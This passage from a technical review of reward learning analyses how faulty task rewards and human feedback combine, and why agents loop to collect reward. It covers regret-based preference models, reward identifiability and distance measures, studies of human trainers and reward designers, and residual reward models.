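Finishing earns 5 + 5λ and looping earns 5.26, so finishing wins only if λ is above 0.263/5, or about 0.053. With λ at 0.03, looping still wins by 5.26 to 5.15, although all the feedback was correct. With λ at 0.1, finishing wins by 5.5 to 5.26.

The same calculation works for any two policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders. The truly better policy wins if

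λ > (task return it gives up) / (true return it gains).

For the best policy to score highest overall, λ must exceed the largest such ratio among all the other policies. In the robot's task, the other policies happen to have the same ratio. For example, making one detour before finishing gives 0.05/0.95, which is also 0.053. In a larger task, the designer would have to find the policy with the largest ratio, which requires knowing how the task reward fails.

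The threshold also depends on the checkpoint reward and the discount factor, which are unrelated to the feedback. If the checkpoint gave a reward of 2 instead of 1, λ would have to exceed 1.1. If the checkpoint reward were 1 but γ were 0.99, the return from looping would be 50.3 and λ would have to exceed 9. A weight that worked well could therefore fail if only the discount factor changed.

Errors in the feedback make λ even harder to choose. Suppose the learned reward wrongly gives 0.94 for the checkpoint. This reward alone would still make the robot finish, but when the designer adds it to the faulty task reward, the robot finishes only if λ exceeds 5. If the task reward is correct and the learned reward gives 2 for the checkpoint, the robot finishes only if λ is below 0.9. A designer who doesn't know which signal is wrong can't tell whether to raise or lower λ.

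### When feedback measures advantage

So far, the learned reward has been an estimate of the true reward. The usual fitting method assumes that people choose between two clips by comparing the total reward in each. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if people instead compare regret, the return each clip gives up relative to the best possible behaviour.

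In one example from Knox and colleagues, every step has a reward of −1 and two clips each last two steps, so both total −2. One clip follows the best route and has zero regret, while the other has a regret of 4. People should pick each clip half of the time if they compare total rewards, but should pick the one with zero regret about 98 percent of the time if they compare regret. Knox and colleagues cite earlier work in which regret described people's choices better than total reward did.

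The regret of a single step is the advantage of its action, measured against the optimal policy, with the sign reversed. Under the regret model, the chance of preferring clip A is therefore

P(A preferred to B) = σ(sum of advantages in A − sum of advantages in B).

This is the usual formula with advantages in place of rewards. Software that fits a "reward" to such choices will actually find an approximation of the optimal advantage. If each action leads to a single next state, the advantage is

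A\*(s, a) = r + γV\*(s′) − V\*(s),

which is the true reward plus a potential-based bonus with Φ = V\*.

For the robot, the advantage under the true reward is 0 for finishing, −0.95 for a detour and 0 for going back. If the designer adds λ times this advantage to the faulty task reward, finishing earns 5 and looping earns (1 − 0.95λ)/0.19 = 5.26 − 5λ. Finishing earns more than looping if λ is above 0.053. This threshold is the same as before because the potential-based part of the advantage lowers the return of every policy by 5λ.

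This result requires the best action in every state to have an advantage of exactly zero, and the fitted function may not satisfy this. As with ordinary learned rewards, adding a constant to every step changes no prediction if the clips have equal lengths. Suppose the fitted function is too high by k at every step. Finishing takes one step and gains λk, while looping goes on forever and gains 10λk. The threshold for λ becomes

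0.263/(5 − 9k).

If k is 0.5, λ must exceed 0.53, ten times the original threshold. If k is above 0.56, no positive λ makes the robot finish. If k is −1, the threshold falls to 0.019. This helps the robot, but the same error could make an agent stop too early in a task where it ought to keep going.

In a task that never ends, the constant would do no harm because it is a potential-based bonus, with Φ = −k/(1 − γ) in every state. But if the robot can finish the task, the potential must be zero at the end, and a constant bonus does not meet this condition.

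As a partial fix, Knox and colleagues suggest including steps from after the end of an episode and scoring them as zero. If a clip ends after one step and has two of these empty steps added, an error of k per step raises its total by k, but raises the total of an ordinary three-step clip by 3k, so comparing the two clips can reveal the error. In 30 randomly generated grid worlds, adding the extra steps brought the highest learned value in each state closer to zero, but not all the way. Agents that used the learned function as a reward performed poorly without the extra steps.

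In 1,080 further runs, Knox and colleagues compared such agents with ones that took the action with the highest learned advantage. Performance differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the researchers could predict which agent did better from whether the optimal policy ends the task and whether an agent maximising the total could find a loop with a positive total. That agent never stopped if it could find such a loop, and always ended the episode if every loop had a negative total. A program generated all the preferences from the regret model, so the experiments assume that people judge by regret and do not test whether they do.

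An agent with accurate advantages could ignore the task reward and take the action with the highest advantage. Adding the two signals makes sense only if the learned advantage function is unreliable in some places where the task reward is informative.

Knox and colleagues also use this result to explain a puzzling practice in language-model training. Developers of chat systems, including ChatGPT, treated each reply as a separate task, even though a conversation has many turns. This is equivalent to setting γ to zero. If the learned score is an advantage, this shortcut is correct, because the best reply has the highest advantage whatever the value of γ. A constant error does not matter either, since it adds the same amount to every reply.

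### What feedback leaves undetermined

The constant is one example of a wider problem. Several rewards can fit the same feedback perfectly, however much of it people provide. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, by Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, works out which changes to the true reward would leave each kind of feedback unchanged.

Potential-based shaping is one such change, and multiplying all rewards by a positive number is another. A third is *next-state redistribution*, which changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps their average the same. For example, suppose that when a robot pushes a box, it succeeds half of the time and slips half of the time. Pushing has an average reward of 1 if success gives 3 and slipping gives −1, and the average is the same if those two rewards are swapped.

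| Unlimited feedback of this kind | What it leaves undetermined |
|---|---|
| Noisy choices between clips of any length | Only the rewards for impossible moves |
| Noisy choices between complete trajectories | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and the rewards for moves the agent can never reach |
| Error-free choices between complete trajectories | At least the same changes, and scale |
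| The policy of an expert who takes better actions more often | Shaping and next-state redistribution |
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |

"Noisy" here means that people follow the Bradley–Terry model with a known level of noise. Noisy choices reveal more than error-free ones because the frequency of mistakes shows how much the two returns differ. If people prefer finishing at once to making one detour before finishing in 72 percent of comparisons, the returns differ by 0.95. If they always prefer finishing at once, the designer learns only that its return is higher.

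Regret-based choices depend on the reward only through the advantage, so, like the noisy expert's choices, they leave both shaping and next-state redistribution undetermined.

These results describe the best case for each kind of feedback, because they assume unlimited data and people whose behavior matches the model exactly. The result in the top row of the table also requires comparisons between clips of different lengths, because equal-length clips would leave the constant from the previous example undetermined.

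### When the environment changes

These ambiguities are mostly harmless if an agent trains on the learned reward alone, in the same environment where people gave the feedback. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proved that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by some combination of shaping, positive scaling and next-state redistribution.

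The result applies to one environment with one discount factor. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows what can happen when either changes. Shaping and scaling remain harmless whatever the environment's transitions, as long as γ stays the same, but next-state redistribution does not. If the box-pushing robot moves to a floor where it never slips, pushing earns a reward of 3 under one of the two reward functions and −1 under the other, although both fitted the training data equally well.

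The paper's example is a slippery grid in which a command to move right takes the agent straight right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. Two rewards each average 1 for choosing right and −1 for choosing left on this grid, but without slipping, one rewards moving right and the other rewards moving left.

Skalse and Abate prove that such reversals are possible even if the two environments differ only slightly. This worst-case result shows that the feedback cannot guarantee a reward that works in the new environment, but it doesn't show that a learning algorithm would usually pick a bad one. The problem with next-state redistribution also disappears if both the true and the learned reward depend only on the state and action, but the designer would have to know that the true reward has this form.

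Changing the discount factor can also make shaping harmful. Suppose the learned reward equals the robot's true reward plus shaping with a potential of −10 at the checkpoint. With γ = 0.9, entering the checkpoint gives a reward of −9 and leaving it gives 10, so the discounted return of a lap is −9 + 0.9 × 10 = 0. If the designer reuses this reward with γ = 0.95, the return of a lap becomes −9 + 0.95 × 10 = 0.5. Looping forever then has a return of 5.13, which is higher than the return from finishing.

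The exact optimal advantage avoids this problem. Knox and colleagues point out that its highest value in every state is zero, so the same actions remain optimal at any discount factor. But if an action has several possible outcomes, its advantage is an average over them and may be wrong when their probabilities change.

### Why the weight has no fixed meaning

The scale of a learned reward matters once the designer adds it to a task reward, because doubling the learned reward then has the same effect as doubling its weight λ. When the agent trains on the learned reward alone, doubling every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

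The Bradley–Terry model can include a number β for how consistently people choose:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β × (return of A − return of B)).

Only the product of β and the returns affects the prediction, so choices alone cannot show whether the evaluators are consistent or the differences in reward are large. Most fitting methods set β to 1. If the evaluators are more consistent than this, with a β of 2, they will prefer finishing at once to making one detour first 87 percent of the time, instead of 72 percent. The fitted model will then put the difference in returns at 1.9 instead of 0.95, and double all the other differences too.

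This can determine whether the robot finishes or loops. With λ at 0.03, the robot loops if the evaluators' β is 1. If their β is 2, the learned reward is twice as large, so the effective weight is 0.06 and the robot finishes. If the evaluators never make mistakes, their choices alone don't limit the scale of the learned reward, because larger rewards always fit those choices slightly better. The scale then depends on when training stops or on any penalty the designer puts on large rewards.

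Normalisation can give λ a stable meaning, but whether it does depends on the method. Suppose the designer uses a simple method, dividing the learned reward by its standard deviation over the robot's three moves (finishing, detouring and going back), with each counted once. The standard deviation is 2.36 for the true reward and 0.45 for the advantage. These two functions rank all policies identically and have the same threshold for λ before normalisation, but afterwards the same λ gives the advantage about five times as much influence as the true reward.

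Dividing by the difference between the best and worst policies' returns avoids this, because shaping doesn't change that difference. It is 5 for both the true reward and the advantage. After this normalisation, λ is the largest difference in return that the feedback can create between any two policies. For the robot, λ has to exceed 0.263, because looping's return is 0.263 higher than finishing's under the task reward. The drawback is that the designer has to find the best and worst policies under the learned reward, or at least estimate their returns.

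### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

The same issues arise when researchers measure how wrong a reward is. The size of the difference between two rewards can be very misleading. Doubling the robot's true reward moves it a distance of 5 but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Adding a reward of 0.9 for the checkpoint moves the reward by 0.9 and adding 1 moves it by 1, yet only the second makes the robot loop.

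*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which ignores differences due to shaping and scale. It first converts each reward to a standard form. For a move from s to s′, it takes the reward, subtracts the average reward for leaving s and adds γ times the average reward for leaving s′, along with a constant. Any potential-based bonus cancels out. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a set of randomly chosen moves. The distance is

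√((1 − ρ)/2),

which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for exactly opposite ones. As *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes, using a correlation also makes EPIC ignore a constant added to every reward. In tasks that can end, this may hide the error that kept the robot looping.

EPIC uses no information about how the environment works, so its averages can include impossible moves. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward model may give inaccurate values for such moves, because its training data contained nothing like them. The paper's alternative, DARD, averages over the moves that the environment produces. Jenner and colleagues object that DARD still evaluates some moves outside the training data, and that its standard form can differ from the original reward by more than shaping.

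*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposed a family of distances that also ignore next-state redistribution. One way to calculate them is to choose any fixed policy, replace each reward with that policy's advantages, divide the advantages by their overall size to remove the scale, and measure the distance between the results.

Suppose the robot's fixed policy is to finish whenever it is at the start. Under the true reward, the only nonzero advantage is −0.95, for a detour. Under the faulty task reward, the detour's advantage is 1 + 0.9 × 4.5 − 5 = 0.05. Dividing each advantage by its size gives −1 and +1. Half the distance between them is 1, the maximum, because the two rewards rank the robot's policies in exactly opposite orders. If the checkpoint reward is 0.9, the detour's advantage is −0.05, which also becomes −1, so the distance from the true reward is 0. Larger tasks usually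 give intermediate distances, but the robot has only one real decision to make.

A small STARC distance between two rewards guarantees that optimising one instead of the other loses little return, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. A large distance guarantees that some change of policy would improve return under one reward but substantially reduce it under the other. Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC provides neither guarantee under their definition of loss. In their experiments, STARC distances tracked the worst-case loss more closely than EPIC or DARD did.

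However, STARC distances depend on the environment, so a reward that scores well in one environment may score badly in another. Like the other distances, they also require the true reward for comparison, which largely limits this use to simulations.

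## Studies of people: what feedback means and how designers misjudge rewards

The previous section treated human feedback as an estimate of reward or of advantage. Whether either interpretation is right depends on what people mean when they praise or scold a learner.

### Praise as a message

*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) compared two hypotheses about how people use praise and scolding. The reward-maximising hypothesis is that people use praise as a reward and expect the learner to collect as much of it as it can. The action-feedback hypothesis is that they expect the learner to take praise to mean that its last action was right, and scolding to mean that it was wrong. To tell the hypotheses apart, the researchers needed a task in which the learner can return to an earlier position, because only people who use praise as a reward need to make sure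 that no loop earns the learner more praise than scolding.

The task was to train a virtual dog to follow a path to a house without stepping into the garden, on a grid of nine squares. In the first experiment, 39 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, watched 24 different dogs make one move each. They responded on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. The researchers added up the responses for a six-step loop along the path, into the garden and back to the start. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people and averaged +1.20, so a dog trying to maximize its total reward could keep gaining by repeating the loop.

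About nine in ten participants said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no feedback, which suggests that people don't simply think dogs care only about the present. Their feedback mostly followed one of two patterns. Seventeen people praised correct steps and scolded wrong ones. Another 17 praised almost any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, so a dog could earn praise by pacing back and forth. Only one person gave feedback that suited a reward-maximising dog.

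The robot from the earlier sections would have the same problem. Suppose its trainer wants it to finish, and gives −0.5 for the detour to the checkpoint, +1 for returning to the start and +1 for finishing. Each piece of feedback makes sense as a comment on the action. But with γ at 0.9, one lap is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.4. Looping forever is then worth 0.4/0.19 = 2.11, while finishing at once is worth 1. A robot that maximises approval will therefore loop, even though the trainer penalises every detour. The trainer could prevent this by making the penalty for the detour larger than 0.71, or by not rewarding the return.

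### Do people adjust when praise backfires?

Most trainers in one experiment still gave such a loop a net positive reward after the learner had improved. Ho and colleagues had 37 people train a single dog over eight simulated days. The dog's moves were fixed in advance. It got better over the first five days, performed perfectly on the next two and walked the six-step loop on the last. The loop earned +0.67 on average, and 24 of the 37 people gave it a positive total.

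*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reported these data again along with new experiments. In one, 41 people trained a dog that performed perfectly for seven days before it walked the loop. This time the total averaged +0.19, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. People still praised the correct steps on the way to the house, but less than at the beginning. Some of the evidence for loops therefore depends on how long training lasts, although the researchers tested only one loop in this experiment.

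Another new experiment tested whether the original scale had confused people by mixing physical rewards with words. Forty people used only physical responses, from shocks to biscuits, and 40 used only praise and scolding. The results hardly differed, with 36 people in the first group and 35 in the second giving feedback that contained at least one profitable loop.

In the most demanding experiments, where the learner responded to feedback, three groups of 180 people trained one of six algorithms. Four of the algorithms maximised feedback, and two used it to infer which behaviour the trainer wanted. People taught all six to stay on the path, but had much more success getting the two that inferred the trainer's intent to enter the house. The other four often collected praise along the path instead. Their trainers did not reduce praise for intermediate steps, and in one experiment they gave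 more of it to the algorithms that planned ahead. Algorithms that were better at maximising feedback were generally harder to train. The result was similar when the learner appeared as a four-year-old child instead of a dog.

In simulations, all six algorithms learned the task from a fixed strategy that rewarded only arrival at the house and punished steps into the garden or backwards along the path. The task could therefore be learned within the time limit, and how the trainers gave feedback explains much of the failure. However, the participants knew that the dogs and children were virtual, and they had only ten short episodes to discover how their learner worked. The learners also received no rewards from the environment, and Ho and colleagues left the question of how such rewards interact with a teacher's to future work.

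### Combining approval with a task reward

TAMER, the early algorithm for learning from trainers, avoids approval loops because it never adds up future approval. It fits a function Ĥ(s, a) to the trainer's responses to predict how much approval action a would get in state s, then takes the action with the highest prediction. At the start, the robot would compare +1 for finishing with −0.5 for detouring, and finish.

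Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, asked how best to combine such a function with a task reward. They called human feedback "informationally rich yet flawed" and the task reward "poor yet flawless". In their earlier work, TAMER agents learned quickly but then levelled off, and agents trained on the task reward often overtook them.

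The new experiments used Mountain Car, the hill-climbing task with a reward of −1 per step. The researchers took two approval functions from a pool of 19 trainers, the best and one of middling quality. They tried eight ways of adding each function to SARSA(λ), a standard algorithm that estimates action values much as Q-learning does. They ran each version at least 30 times for 500 episodes.

| Use of the predicted approval | Result, compared with the task reward alone |
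|---|---|
| Add it to the reward, with a fading weight | Better |
| Give it to the learner as an extra input | Worse |
| Use it as the starting action values | Small and inconsistent gain |
| Add it permanently to the action values | Better |
| Offer "do what the trainer favours" as an extra action | Better with the best trainer, much worse with the typical one |
| Add it to the action values only when choosing, with a fading weight | Better, and the best method overall |
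| Let it choose the action outright, with a fading probability | Better, and close to the best |
| Turn it into a potential-based bonus | Least effect of all |

These results are for learners whose value estimates started low, at about −120. Approval helped less when the estimates started at zero. Since every step in Mountain Car gives a reward of −1, an estimate of zero is too high and can only fall as the agent gains experience. If the trainer's function steers the agent towards good actions first, the estimates for those actions fall first, and the untried bad actions look better by comparison.

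The potential-based version failed to help for a different reason. It set each state's potential to the highest approval that any action there would get, which discards the information about which action the trainer prefers. For the robot, the highest approval is +1 both at the start (for finishing) and at the checkpoint (for returning), so the two states get the same potential and the scolding for the detour has no effect. Knox and Stone concluded that approval seems to carry information about which action is better in a given state, but little about which states are better. They added that their trainers might have adapted to TAMER, which does not use information about states.

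Knox and Stone's follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (2012), retested the four successful methods over a range of weights in Mountain Car and in Cart Pole, the pole-balancing task. The two methods that influence only the choice of action did best in both tasks and worked over a wider range of weights. Adding approval to the reward, which Knox and Stone said was what researchers most often suggested, made no significant difference in Cart Pole even at its best weight.

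They also built a version that lets a person step in during training. The influence of approval grows in situations where the trainer has recently given feedback and fades elsewhere. Agents that used this version outscored agents without a trainer. However, each condition had only three runs, too few for statistical significance, and one of the researchers did all the training.

Both papers assumed the task reward was correct and used approval to speed up learning, so their rankings do not show which method best repairs a wrong reward. The robot example suggests that the choice of method would matter for repair too. Its faulty task reward gives 5 for finishing and 1 for the checkpoint. If the designer adds the trainer's approval to this reward with a weight λ, finishing earns 5 + λ and looping earns 5.26 + 2.11λ. No positive weight makes the robot finish, because the approval, summed over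 time, also favours looping.

Now suppose the robot has learned the best possible action values under the faulty reward, and the designer adds approval to these values only when the robot chooses an action. Finishing then scores 5 + λ and detouring scores 5.26 − 0.5λ, so the robot finishes if λ is above about 0.18. This works because the robot never adds up the approval over successive steps. But if the weight λ fades, as it did in most of the successful methods, the robot goes back to looping once λ falls below that level. Fading keeps a trainer's mistakes from overriding a correct task reward, but it also removes the trainer's corrections to a faulty one.

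### Approval as evidence about the right action

Griffith and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, treated each response as uncertain evidence about whether an action is the best one. Let C be the chance that a response is correct, and Δ the number of times the trainer has approved of the action minus the number of times the trainer has disapproved. The probability that the action is right is then

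C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

If C is 0.8 and the trainer has approved of finishing three times, this gives 0.512/(0.512 + 0.008) = 0.985. The agent multiplies this by the probability that finishing is best, which it estimates from the task reward. It does the same for the other actions and rescales the results so they add to 1.

Suppose the robot's experience of the faulty task reward makes it 90 percent sure that detouring is best. After the three approvals, it would choose to finish with a probability of 0.88. The size of the praise doesn't affect this, and praise for returning to the start cannot make the detour more attractive. But if more experience raises the robot's confidence in detouring to 99.9 percent, it would choose to finish with a probability of only 0.06 after the same three approvals. The trainer would have to keep giving feedback to prevent the robot from looping. Griffith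 and colleagues used simulated teachers, so their results are better evidence of the algorithm's tolerance for errors than of how people teach.

Policy shaping, like TAMER, assumes that a trainer's opinion of an action does not depend on what the learner usually does. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption with another virtual dog. Participants first watched the dog perform a task badly, moderately well or perfectly for two episodes. In the third episode, the dog always took the same moderately good route, and the researchers compared responses to its first step on a scale from −50 to 50. On average, participants praised the step when it improved on the dog's earlier behavior (+9.8 after bad performance) and punished it otherwise (−18.3 after moderately good performance and −10.8 after perfect performance).

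Their algorithm, COACH, therefore treats feedback as an advantage. After each action, it raises or lowers the probability of that action in proportion to the feedback. Without feedback, the probability stays the same, so a trainer can stop praising an action once the learner has adopted it.

TAMER, by contrast, can unlearn an action when the praise for it becomes weaker. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this with a wheeled robot. They rewarded it many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball, and then trained it to drive forward near a cylinder. With both objects present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after one more reward for staying, it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier total, so TAMER lowered its estimate for staying below its estimate for driving. Under COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely.

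COACH learned five behaviours on this robot, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that combined separately trained parts. The trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used strategies that COACH supports, so the results show what the algorithm can do with a skilled teacher, but not how well other people could train it.

COACH can still create loops in some settings. People respond late and sometimes want to reward a whole sequence of actions, so the real-time version also credits each response to earlier actions, with a weight that shrinks with each step back in time. If the weight for the previous action is 0.95, the praise for returning to the start adds 0.95 to the robot's credit for the detour, which outweighs the scolding of −0.5.

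### What people compare when they choose between clips

Preference comparisons raise the same question, since people may judge a clip by the rewards in it or by the quality of the decisions it shows. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of two clips of a car. In one, the car drives at high speed towards a brick wall. In the other, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because it ends before the car hits the wall. The second has the lower regret because escaping with a scrape was the best the car could do.

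To find out which of the two describes people better, the researchers taught participants a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each step cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. After practising, each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed people who had misunderstood the game, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

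They then measured how well each account predicted the choices, using the same logistic loss as ordinary reward-model training. The loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. This means the typical probability (the geometric mean) assigned to a person's actual choice was 50 percent for guessing, 54 percent for summed reward and 57 percent for regret. Regret predicted the choices better than summed reward, but it left most of the variation in them unexplained.

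A second analysis used only pairs of clips with the same difference in total reward. People still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's prospects more, which total reward cannot explain.

With between 18 and about 90 preferences, the regret model produced a near-optimal policy more often than the summed-reward model did, but with 180 or more, both always did. This comparison was fairly generous to the summed-reward model, because Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of preferences solely to improve its results. Without that batch, its policies were worse than acting at random.

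If people do judge by regret, a reward model fitted in the usual way is sensitive to constant errors, as described in the previous section. But the evidence that they do comes from one small game with predictable moves, whose exact payoffs the participants had learned beforehand. The regret model assumes that people can tell which decisions were best, and they may not be able to when they judge an unfamiliar robot or a long text.

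### When human labels and game scores disagree

Atari games allowed an early comparison of human judgements with a programmed score. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues hid the score from their agents and trained them on contractors' comparisons of short clips. On Q\*bert, in which a character hops around a pyramid of cubes, the agent never got past the first level. The researchers suggested that short clips of this game are confusing and hard to judge.

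In the driving game Enduro, training an agent on human labels led to a higher score than training it with the same algorithm on the score itself. An agent that drives at random rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom earns points to learn from. The contractors tended to prefer clips that showed any progress towards overtaking, which gave the agent something to learn from much earlier. Their labels matched the score less exactly but were more useful for training, so a disagreement between human labels and a task reward does not by itself show that the labels are a problem. In a separate demonstration, the researchers used comparisons to teach an Enduro agent to drive level with other cars, which the score does not reward.

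In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) extended the approach to nine games and added recordings of human play. Without training on the score, their agents beat an imitation-only baseline in seven games and exceeded human performance in two. The researchers also stopped updating the finished reward models and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward kept rising while the actual score collapsed, which showed that a reward model that had worked while people kept correcting it could still fail once the corrections stopped.

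### How designers write rewards

Experts who write reward functions make errors similar to those of the dog trainers. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, 92 percent of whom said they had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. The researchers then observed 30 people designing rewards this way. The participants came from four US research universities, and most were doctoral students. All had taken an in-depth course on reinforcement learning or had used or studied it in research.

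Each participant had an hour to train an agent in Hungry Thirsty, a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The goal is for the agent to be hungry for as few of the 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at every step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose a learning algorithm and its settings, and defined a reward with four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. One correct reward is 1 whenever the agent is fed and 0 otherwise. The available algorithms could learn from it, yet 97 percent of participants wrote something more elaborate.

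Sixteen of the 30 designers submitted a reward that did not encode the task, meaning that for at least one placement of food and water, the best policy under that reward earned less than the best possible score. Twenty-five of the rewards were correct when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 were correct when they were in opposite corners, so a designer who tested only neighbouring corners could have missed the fault.

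One participant ranked being neither hungry nor thirsty best, with a reward of 1, and being both worst, with −1. Being hungry but not thirsty got 0.3 and being thirsty but not hungry got −0.35, because the participant thought quenching thirst mattered more than eating. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 on most steps and never eating, even though the ranking seems sensible.

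In Booth and colleagues' transcripts, 83 percent of participants weighed how good each state was by itself while designing their rewards, and only about 30 percent mentioned how rewards would add up over time. The dog trainers also commented on single moves without adding them up, but they were laypeople who had reason to think the learner would understand them, whereas the experts knew their agents would maximise the sum of rewards.

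The researchers also looked for rewards that suited one algorithm too closely. Using three standard algorithms with fixed settings, they retrained agents on all the rewards from the 22 participants who had tried several and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layout. For 15 of the 22 (68 percent), a reward the participant had tried and rejected did substantially better than the final choice with at least one algorithm. In one case, agents trained on a rejected reward averaged about 28 fed steps per episode, while agents trained on the submitted one averaged 0.2. The criterion was lenient, since any rejected reward could count with any of the three algorithms, and an advantage of four fed steps per episode was enough.

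In simulations, Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 different rewards for the same task and ranked the rewards by the agents' true scores. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost uncorrelated with the old one (rank correlation 0.07). With one reward, the agent was fed for about 47 steps per episode at 0.8 and about 6 at 0.99. A designer who tunes a reward until the agent performs well may therefore have found one that suits the current settings but doesn't describe the task well.

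With 30 participants, the 53 percent error rate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 36 to 70 percent. Participants also spent about an hour on an unfamiliar grid, while product designers may work for months, which gives them more time to find mistakes, but they have far more than four numbers to get right. The researchers could check every reward against an exact score in Hungry Thirsty. Designers of real systems often have no such score, so they could make the same mistakes without finding out.

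## Simulation experiments: learning a correction to a wrong reward from preferences

The designers in Booth and colleagues' study repaired their rewards by hand. They trained an agent, watched it, changed a number and tried again. Researchers have since automated parts of this loop by starting from the designer's reward and fitting a correction term to preference comparisons. Most of the evidence for this approach comes from simulations with a hidden true reward.

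### Learning only the difference

Any true reward equals a proxy reward plus some correction g:

true reward = proxy reward + g(s, a, s′).

The equation assumes nothing about the proxy, because g is simply the difference between the two rewards. Learning g instead of the whole reward saves data only if g is the simpler function, as it is for the looping robot, whose faulty reward needs a change only at the checkpoint. (A potential-based g would be useless here, since it would leave looping optimal.)

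If the proxy is pure noise, the correction g has to cancel the noise and also supply the entire true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this with a randomly initialised neural network as the proxy in a small grid world. Their repair method did not reach near-optimal performance, and they suggest learning a reward from scratch when a designer has no informative reward.

To fit g, the software uses the same logistic loss as for an ordinary reward model, but predicts each choice from the fixed proxy's return plus the total of g. As before, if an evaluator prefers finishing to looping, lowering the robot's checkpoint reward by 0.5 fits that choice as well as raising the reward for finishing by 2.63. A repair method therefore needs a way to choose between corrections that fit equally well. It also needs a way to choose which behaviours to show the evaluator.

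### Residual Reward Models

*Residual Reward Models* applies the decomposition to robots. The designer's reward is the prior r₀, and a neural network learns the correction, or residual, r′:

learned reward = r₀(s, a) + r′(s, a, r₀(s, a)).

The prior appears twice because its value is also an input to the network. With this input, the network can easily learn a rule such as "subtract a lot wherever the prior is high".

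In the simulated manipulation tasks, the agent practises for 5,000 steps and stores its experience. The evaluator then compares 50 pairs of 50-step clips from this store. The software updates the residual, but never the prior, and recalculates the rewards of all stored experience before the agent continues.

The last layer of the network keeps the residual between −1 and 1. This bound replaces the penalty on large residuals that would follow from assuming the true reward is normally distributed around the prior. It limits how large an error the method can fix. If the robot's checkpoint gave a reward of 4 instead of 1, looping would earn (3 − 0.9)/0.19 = 11.05 and finishing only 6, even with a residual of −1 on both moves of the loop and +1 for finishing.

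As a safeguard, the method divides the prior by its standard deviation when that is above 1. If the standard deviation were calculated by counting each of the robot's three moves once, the rewards of 5 and 4 would shrink to 2.31 and 1.85. With the same residuals, looping would then be worth −0.25 and finishing 3.31. This step made no difference in the experiments because the priors were already small enough.

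The priors came from three sources:

- *A hand-written guess.* In most manipulation tasks, this was the negative of two distances added together, from the robot's hand to the object and from the object to the goal.
- *A language model.* GPT-5 received a description of the task and the simulator's source code and wrote a reward program. The researchers sampled five programs and kept the one that ran best.
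- *Imitation.* An algorithm inferred a reward from demonstrations, 50 of them for each task in which the agent received positions and velocities directly.

### Results on robot tasks

The researchers tested the method on eight simulated tasks with ten random seeds each. Four tasks involved manipulating objects such as buttons and doors, two involved walking, and two involved manipulation from camera images. A program that knew the true reward made the comparisons. The agents learned more efficiently with each of the three kinds of prior than with PEBBLE, a method that learns the whole reward from preferences.

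The preference comparisons were essential to these results. On two of the manipulation tasks, agents trained on a prior alone succeeded at most 60 percent of the time, while agents trained with a residual as well reached 100 percent. In the image-based tasks, the priors could not use the object's current position, and agents trained on them alone hardly ever succeeded.

Success also depended on how the prior was built into the reward. On the button-pressing task, the researchers fine-tuned a reward model learned from demonstrations using preferences, and success levelled off at 20 percent. When they left the same model unchanged and added a residual, success reached 100 percent. They attribute the difference to the change of training objective partway through fine-tuning. They found that the gradient used to update the reward model fell almost to zero immediately after the change, so the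 model stopped learning.

GPT-5 wrote a plausible but misleading prior for a walking robot's reward. It chose the right quantities (speed, upright posture and height) but added them together, whereas the true reward multiplies posture by speed. Under GPT-5's prior, a robot that stood still at the right height could get half of the maximum reward. The residual had to cancel part of that reward before the robot could learn to walk, and training was slower than with a hand-written prior that rewarded only an upright torso.

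The researchers also reversed the sign of the hand-written prior on the button-pressing task, so that it penalised progress. The agent still reached 100 percent success, because the network learned that lower prior values went with preferred behaviour. For example, if the reversed prior gives −0.3 where the original gave 0.3, a residual of +0.6 restores the original value. On a door-unlocking task, however, an agent with a reversed prior learned more slowly than PEBBLE, which had no prior.

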